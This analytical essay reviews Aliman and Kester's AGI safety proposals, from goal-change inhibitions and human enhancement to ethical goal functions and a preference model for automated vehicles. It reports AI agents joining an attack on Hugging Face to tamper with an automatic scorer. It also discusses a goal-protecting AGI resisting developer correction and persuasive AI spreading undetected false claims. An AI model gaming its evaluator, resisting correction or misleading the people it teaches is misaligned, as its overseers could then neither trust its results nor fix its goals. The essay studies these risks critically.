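The last safeguard is a mechanism to stop the AGI from developing harmful goals of its own out of self-interest. Aliman and Kester refer to AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity and prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. Goertzel would build it to strongly resist changing its preprogrammed goals or rapidly changing its general intelligence. The mechanism would fail if the AGI acquired a harmful goal that nobody gave it, or got around the limit on its growth.

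But an inhibition against changing goals could make matters worse even if it works perfectly. If the household robot's score counts only objects on the floor, the inhibition preserves that mistake. Only the developers should be able to correct the score, but a robot that protects its goals strongly enough might resist them too.

The harm in the 2026 incidents came from AIs pursuing their assigned tasks too ruthlessly, so a barrier against new, self-interested goals would probably not have stopped it. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Anthropic likewise found that its models were still trying to solve the exercises.

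### Ethical enhancement

All four safeguards leave the AGI with the goals people gave it, so Aliman and Kester also propose ethical enhancement for the people who set those goals. Developers have to know which values they intend before they can write them down as prioritised goals. The enhancement would improve this self-knowledge, including people's awareness of their own ethical abilities and limits.

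A developer of the household robot might rank photographs of tidied rooms and place the emptiest room last because the passport is missing. She would learn that her idea of tidiness includes being able to find things. Aliman and Kester would add debiasing training, which teaches people to notice and correct systematic errors in their judgement, and methods from behavioural ethics, the study of how well-meaning people come to act unethically. Later, the AGI could teach developers through games and give each of them personal feedback. Aliman and Kester also want teams with varied worldviews, so that one group's assumptions do not determine the goals.

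There is fairly good evidence that debiasing training works for the errors it targets. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested single training sessions against six biases. An interactive game with personal feedback reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. A video had smaller effects. The improvement extended to kinds of problem the training had not covered. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested for transfer outside the laboratory by giving 290 graduate students an unannounced business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already taken the training were less likely than those who had not to choose an inferior option that confirmed an initial hypothesis. Who trained first depended on the students' timetable,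 which is a somewhat weaker design than random assignment.

So the effects can last for months and transfer to at least one realistic decision. But these exercises have better and worse answers, which choices between values often lack. Training might lead a developer to check whether customers want empty floors, instead of looking only for evidence that they do. It would not settle the dispute between the owner who wants a clear floor and the child who wants to keep the jigsaw out.

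### Cognitive enhancement

For cognitive enhancement, Aliman and Kester start from a conjecture by the cybernetician Ross Ashby. He suggested that intellectual power may amount to "power of appropriate selection", the ability to pick the right option from many, and that people could amplify it as they amplify physical power. Suppose a developer has 64 candidate scoring rules for the robot, and software finds test cases that split the remaining rules evenly between two verdicts. Judging six such cases leaves her with one rule, because 2⁶ is 64. The software has amplified her power of selection without changing her brain. Her verdicts still have to be right, so Aliman and Kester want ethical enhancement to come first.

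Aliman and Kester list methods that people could try immediately, including mental training, neurofeedback (in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live measure of it), non-invasive brain stimulation, drugs, and brain-computer interfaces that combine signals from several people to reach a decision. They call these methods primitive and clearly insufficient, and look to later technology for larger gains.

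Some of the longest follow-up studies of training are of mental training. The ACTIVE trial in the United States randomly assigned 2,832 older adults to training in memory, reasoning or processing speed, or to no training. Ten years later, Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014) found that the reasoning group was still ahead on reasoning by 0.23 standard deviations, which would put its average member at about the 59th percentile of the untrained group. The speed group was ahead on speed by 0.66, or about the 75th percentile, and the memory group's advantage had disappeared. The gains were largely limited to the ability each group had practised. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training and found no convincing benefit for wider abilities such as reasoning or arithmetic when the control group had also done some activity.

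This gives little reason to expect mental training to make people better at choosing goals, a much broader skill than any of these programmes taught. It seems more promising to have people practise the task itself by writing goals and seeing how a machine's behaviour differs from what they meant.

Aliman and Kester also defend enhancement by arguing that, although it cannot guarantee the prevention of an unethical AGI, neither can abstaining from it. This is true, but it does not favour enhancement. If the risk of an unethical AGI were 20% without enhancement and 30% with it, neither course would guarantee safety, but abstaining would be safer. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that early, ethical enhancement improves the odds, and none of these trials measured whether people wrote better goals for a machine.

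### The AGI as teacher

The AGI trains the people who choose its goals, and Aliman and Kester rely on periodic safety checks to address this circularity. Whether the checks are enough depends partly on how well people can resist or even notice a faulty lesson.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive current models are in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. In a later experiment with real money, AI raised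 donations by about 21 pence out of a possible pound, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The results on accuracy matter more for a teacher. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. So a developer's feeling of having been taught well is little reason to trust the lesson.

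Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method similar to the proposed AGI-assisted training. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written instead. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, as the AI tended to do, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Longer training might work better, and persuasion is a different skill from ethical judgement, but the result offers little support for the idea that people improve quickly by learning from a more capable machine.

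Other findings are more reassuring. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished, so developers could slow their teacher down and have time to question each claim. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months. But a teacher would meet the same developers repeatedly, while the AI in these experiments spent a median of only 14 minutes with each person.

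The safety checks would therefore have to cover the lessons as well as the AGI's behaviour, and the checkers should be people the AGI has never taught. Developers could record their judgements on a set of difficult cases before the first lesson, and the checkers could examine how those judgements change. This would show the direction of any shift, but the checkers would still have to decide whether the developers had learned something or the AGI had merely persuaded them.

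## Writing the goals: what the authors did next

In 2018 Aliman and Kester wanted to improve the people who write an AGI's goals, but did not say what those people should write. From 2019 they worked on who should write the goals and in what form. In 2025 Kester and other colleagues fitted a first version to choices people had actually made.

### Who sets the goals

In *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, a 2019 conference paper, Aliman, Kester and colleagues place a system on two separate axes, its ability to solve problems and its ethical ability, which is based on values that people have encoded as numbers. As with the household robot, a machine can get better at solving problems without improving ethically. Society would therefore write the scoring rule, which they call an ethical goal function, and manufacturers would build the machine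 that pursues it. Self-awareness remains in the plan but has a narrower role. They give a "self-aware" system as their example of one that could reliably keep to such a function.

In the same year, a TNO team including Elands, Huizing and Kester applied this division to the armed forces. In their scheme, the legislature writes an ethical goal function that includes the laws of war. For each mission, the government and military authorities set strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical one. The manufacturer tests beforehand that the system follows both functions, and the courts decide who is accountable for anything unlawful. The system, which may never change its goal function, searches for the highest-scoring course of action and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it.

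Programmers often leave a system's goals implicit in its code, where outsiders can't inspect them and they are hard to change later. A separate, public function would help with both problems. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate these advantages.

The line between goals and problem-solving is less clear than the scheme implies. Suppose one course of action has a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring −50, while another always scores 2. The first is better on average (9 − 5 = 4), but the second is better in the worst case. Elands and colleagues mention both ways of comparing uncertain outcomes as algorithms the system might use, but do not say who should choose between them. That choice determines how much risk of disaster the machine accepts, so it surely belongs to the legislature.

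Their rule on overriding the machine is also worrying. Anyone who intervenes against a plan derived from the goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision in court. This would discourage a commander from intervening when the function is wrong, yet the 2018 paper's case for controllability depended on people being willing to intervene.

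### What the goals should score

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* starts from "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would abhor. In one example, a machine told to make everyone flourish secretly carries out a genocide until the few people left all flourish. If its goal function scores average flourishing from 0 to 10, a million survivors who average 9 score higher than eight billion people who average 5, so the machine chooses the genocide. A better psychological definition of flourishing would not change this.

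Aliman and Kester blame what they call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. The people who write the utility function score the final state as remote observers would, and leave out how they feel now about the way the machine gets there. When they call the result perverse, they are judging it from the perspective they left out. Aliman and Kester therefore replace U(s′), which scores only an outcome s′, with Uₓ(s, a, s′), which is a particular person x's score for the whole change from a starting state s, through an action a, to s′. If people who imagine the genocide rate it at −100, the machine no longer prefers it.

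Augmented utilitarianism scores four things together: the agent, the action, the outcome and the experience of the person evaluating them. Aliman and Kester contrast this with virtue ethics, which focuses on the agent, duty-based ethics, which focuses on the action, and consequentialism, which focuses on the outcome. They also want technology to help with the evaluation. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about a future situation, so they might first experience it in virtual reality. This use of technology takes over part of the role that ethical enhancement had in the 2018 paper.

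Later research complicates that hope. Gros's Utrecht thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), which Kester co-supervised, reports experiments with text, images and 3D video. Immersive formats promoted outcome-oriented reasoning, even though augmented utilitarianism was supposed to correct an excessive focus on outcomes. Because the medium changes people's answers, somebody has to decide which medium gives better ones.

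People also cannot score every possible future, as Aliman and Kester concede. People would easily reject the genocide once somebody had thought of it, but a capable machine is likely to find plans that nobody has imagined.

It is also unclear whether augmented utilitarianism is a descriptive or a normative theory. In a 2022 book chapter, Aliman and Kester call it descriptive and non-normative, meaning that it studies how people judge, not how they ought to. Yet in the disentanglement paper, goal functions ideally encode what humans *should* want. Surveys can establish what people want, but deriving what they should want from that requires a standard. Aliman and Kester leave the choice of standard to society and suggest well-being as a candidate, so choosing the measure is still a normative decision.

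### Variety and voting

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that a goal function also has to contain enough detail. The argument comes from Ashby, the cybernetician whose idea of amplified intelligence they had used in 2018. His law of requisite variety holds that a system needs enough variety in its responses to cope with a variety of problems. Aliman and Kester imagine an attacker who looks for situations that people judge differently but the function scores the same.

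Suppose the household robot gives a jigsaw to charity, in one case with the child's agreement and in the other without asking. If the function depends only on where the objects end up, it has to give both cases the same score, however it is adjusted. Aliman and Kester conclude that it needs information about the agent, the action, the person affected and the person judging, including that person's feelings and culture. A consequentialist could reply that the child's sense of betrayal is part of the outcome, which would distinguish the two cases without a new kind of function. Either way, the law gives only a necessary condition, because a function can contain every relevant factor and still weigh them badly.

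The same paper proposes a way to combine the preferences of N people:

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a group of related, measurable factors. The function fᵢⁿ turns the group into a score for person n, and wᵢⁿ is the weight that person gives the group. Each person's weights add up to 1, as if each person had one vote to divide. People need to agree on the list of factors, how to add up the scores and how to check the result, but not on their preferences.

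This offers a way to settle the dispute over the jigsaw on the floor. Suppose the owner gives a score of 0.8 to clearing the floor and 0.2 to leaving the jigsaw alone, while the child gives 0.1 and 0.9. Clearing it away totals 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and leaving it totals 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so the robot leaves it. If a second adult with the owner's preferences moves in, the child is outvoted by 1.7 to 1.3. The formula also doesn't require everyone's scores to use the same scale. If the child's scores ran from 0 to 10 and the adults' from 0 to 1, the child would outweigh 13 such adults.

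Because moral views change, Aliman and Kester want society to revise the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, and to check it against an agreed measure such as well-being or satisfaction with the AI. They call this cycle a socio-technological feedback loop. They also hope the task will become easier, since people's experiences might become more alike and their moral judgements might converge if machines promoted everyone's well-being. The function would then have less variety to capture, but this is an uncomfortable aim. A machine that made people more uniform, or merely persuaded them to be satisfied, could pass the check without serving them well.

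### The case against any utility function

Peter Eckersley objected to the whole approach in a 2018 paper subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". The argument, as Aliman and Kester relay it, draws on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Suppose world A has 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and world Z has 10,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. Total utilitarianism adds up welfare, so it scores Z ten times higher than A, a conclusion most people find repugnant. Other rankings have other problems, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that none can satisfy a certain set of ethical requirements all at once. A machine that maximised any ranking would therefore have to violate at least one of those requirements, possibly on a very large scale.

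Aliman and Kester agree that this makes functions of outcomes alone a safety risk, but reply that the theorem does not apply to functions that also depend on the mental states of the people doing the ranking. People today might find a move to Z repugnant, while people already living in something like Z might be just as appalled by a move to A, because most of them might have to die out first. Under augmented utilitarianism, both groups can be right about their own case.

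The reply avoids the theorem by giving up a single ranking that holds for everyone, but it doesn't show that even one group's judgements are consistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent their preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Arrhenius's requirements are hard to give up because each seems right to many people, so the judgements that the function is supposed to model could well conflict in the same way. One alternative is a machine that stays uncertain about its objectives. The feedback loop has some of the same benefit, since society can correct the function later, but between revisions the machine acts as if the function were right.

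### A goal function for automated vehicles

The practical work has moved from AGI to cars. Gros (2024) argued for vehicles that combine machine learning with explicit, symbolic goal functions, and proposed augmented utilitarianism as the way to develop them. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) then estimated such a function from data for the first time. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant read 24 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions for an automated vehicle or no action.

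The options differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how far the person harmed was responsible for the danger, that person's age, the legality of the vehicle's action and environmental harm. The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which adds up a weight for each feature of an option to get its utility. They estimated separate weights for critical scenarios, which involve severe injury or death, and for non-critical ones. These are some of the weights they published:

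| Attribute | Levels compared | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury / death (critical); none / minor injury (non-critical) | 0.45 / −0.70 | 1.09 / −0.03 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress (critical) or none (non-critical) / severe trauma | −0.99 / −1.54 | 0.02 / −1.99 |
| Responsibility of person harmed | Full / none | 0.00 / −1.89 | −0.23 / −0.72 |
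| Age of person harmed | Over 80 / child | 0.00 / −1.30 | −0.48 / −0.80 |
| Legality of vehicle's action | Legal / severe violation | 0.00 / −1.87 | 0.02 / −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal / high | 0.00 / −0.60 | −0.34 / −1.00 |

In the model, the probability of choosing option A over option B is 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)), where U is an option's utility. Suppose a vehicle has to cause a minor injury either to someone who ran into the road without looking or to someone on a pedestrian crossing, and everything else is equal. The non-critical weights are −0.23 and −0.72, a difference of 0.49, so the model predicts that about 62% of people would spare the pedestrian on the crossing. In a critical scenario, the difference is 1.89 and the figure rises to 87%.

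Simplified models with about 14 parameters each correctly predicted, on average, 63.8% of the choices that the researchers had held back from fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had removed or merged features because many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated. The fuller models, which produced the weights above, may be more or less accurate.

The accuracy is modest partly because participants disagree. If 62% of people prefer an option, even a perfect model of the group will be wrong about the other 38%. Gros and colleagues measured agreement between participants at 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 0.67 is the conventional minimum for tentative conclusions. They regard such differences as legitimate and suggest that later models could represent groups with different values. For now the function uses one set of weights for everyone, although the 2019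 formula gave each person their own. A vehicle that always took the option with the higher utility would follow a 62% majority every time.

Some of the weights would make strange rules. In critical scenarios, a minor traffic violation carries a larger penalty (−1.71) than a moderate one (−1.24), and harm to an adult aged 20 to 49 carries a larger penalty (−1.77) than harm to a child (−1.30). The margins of error are wide, so these differences may only be noise, but a vehicle using the weights would still act on them.

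Before comparing utilities, the function applies its most important rule, which does not come from the weights. It always selects a non-critical level of physical harm over a critical one. Gros and colleagues based this rule on a pilot study with ten people. They expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, so no task in the main experiment offered a choice between the two levels. The rule is plausible, but the experiment did not test, for example, how participants would trade a small risk of severe injury against a certain minor one.

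Only 8% of the sample mainly travelled by car, and only 19% of participants thought the six attributes were definitely enough. The results are therefore weak evidence of what Dutch society wants, and even weaker evidence for other countries or for an AGI that acts far beyond traffic. Participants often called it ethically problematic to favour the young, and Gros and colleagues note that German law forbids it, yet age affected the choices. A function that copies those choices would also copy the effect of age. The feedback loop is supposed to catch such problems, and the researchers' next step is to show people the vehicle's decisions, with the reasons for them, in simulations.

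### If the machine might be a person

Using a goal function assumes that the machine will pursue whatever goals people write. Aliman's doctoral thesis distinguishes such machines, called Type I systems, from Type II systems, which might not pursue those goals. Unlike Type I systems, Type II systems can consciously create and understand explanations. The thesis classifies all current AI as Type I.

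In *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (2020), Aliman, Elands and colleagues define Type II systems as those able to form hypotheses about what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what they themselves could have done. Humans meet this definition but a superintelligence might not, and the authors do not consider Type II systems inherently more dangerous. The definition is hard to apply because language models now answer what-if questions fluently, and the paper gives no test for whether such a system belongs in Type II.

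The division leads to what they call the AI safety paradox, in which control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements", so more of one tends to mean less of the other. People can control a Type I system with a goal function, but it understands too little to model human morality. A Type II system could understand morality and develop shared values with people, but its behaviour would depend on knowledge that it has yet to create, which nobody can predict. The authors present this as a metaphor, and unpredictability would not necessarily make such a system uncontrollable. For example, laws limit what scientists do even though nobody can predict what they will discover.

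This makes the 2018 barrier against harmful self-interest harder to defend. If the AGI were Type II, its goals might come from its self-organisation, and a fixed inhibition might not hold. Imposing one might also be wrong. Aliman and colleagues cite the view that such systems would deserve rights similar to humans', including freedom from slavery, and recommend granting them moral status and personhood, partly to prevent malicious responses. A barrier that suppressed such a system's interests could provoke the hostility it was meant to prevent. A narrower barrier might be defensible, since societies also stop people from harming others for their own gain, though mostly through laws and institutions rather than by redesigning people's motives.

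Type II systems would also be less transparent. To protect them from attackers, the paper suggests encrypting their cognitive processes, whereas under the 2018 proposal developers were supposed to see into those processes. Developers could keep a key, but a system with the rights of a person might have a claim to privacy.

In 2018 Aliman and Kester favoured proactive measures against accidents and warned that a reactive approach might be reckless. In the 2020 paper, Aliman and colleagues want both proactive and reactive measures, because nobody can foresee everything that malicious people will invent. UK AISI's changes to its tests after the 2026 incident are a good example of reactive correction. Reactive correction works only if people can still respond after the first failure, so it cannot replace prevention for the worst risks.

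### Who took up the 2018 paper

Self-awareness was the foundation of the 2018 proposal. In Aliman's thesis, it became one of ten groups of strategies, alongside goal functions, the feedback loop and security measures. The list does not include human enhancement under that name, although the 2020 paper still calls conscientious enhancement a valid strategy.

The 2018 paper has had little visible influence outside the authors' own circle. Aliman and Kester cited it in 2019 to support the need for self-awareness and for research on attacks that trick an AGI into unethical acts. Kester also co-wrote the paper by Elands and colleagues, the 2020 paper and the paper by Gros and colleagues, but all three build on the 2019 work and do not cite the 2018 paper.

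The goal function has spread further. Reed (2021), which Kester co-wrote, calls on governments to define ethical goal functions for connected and automated vehicles as an urgent step, and allows the functions to differ between regions. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) repeats the proposal and credits the concept to Aliman and Kester's 2019 work. Even this uptake is not fully independent, because it came through the paper Kester co-wrote.
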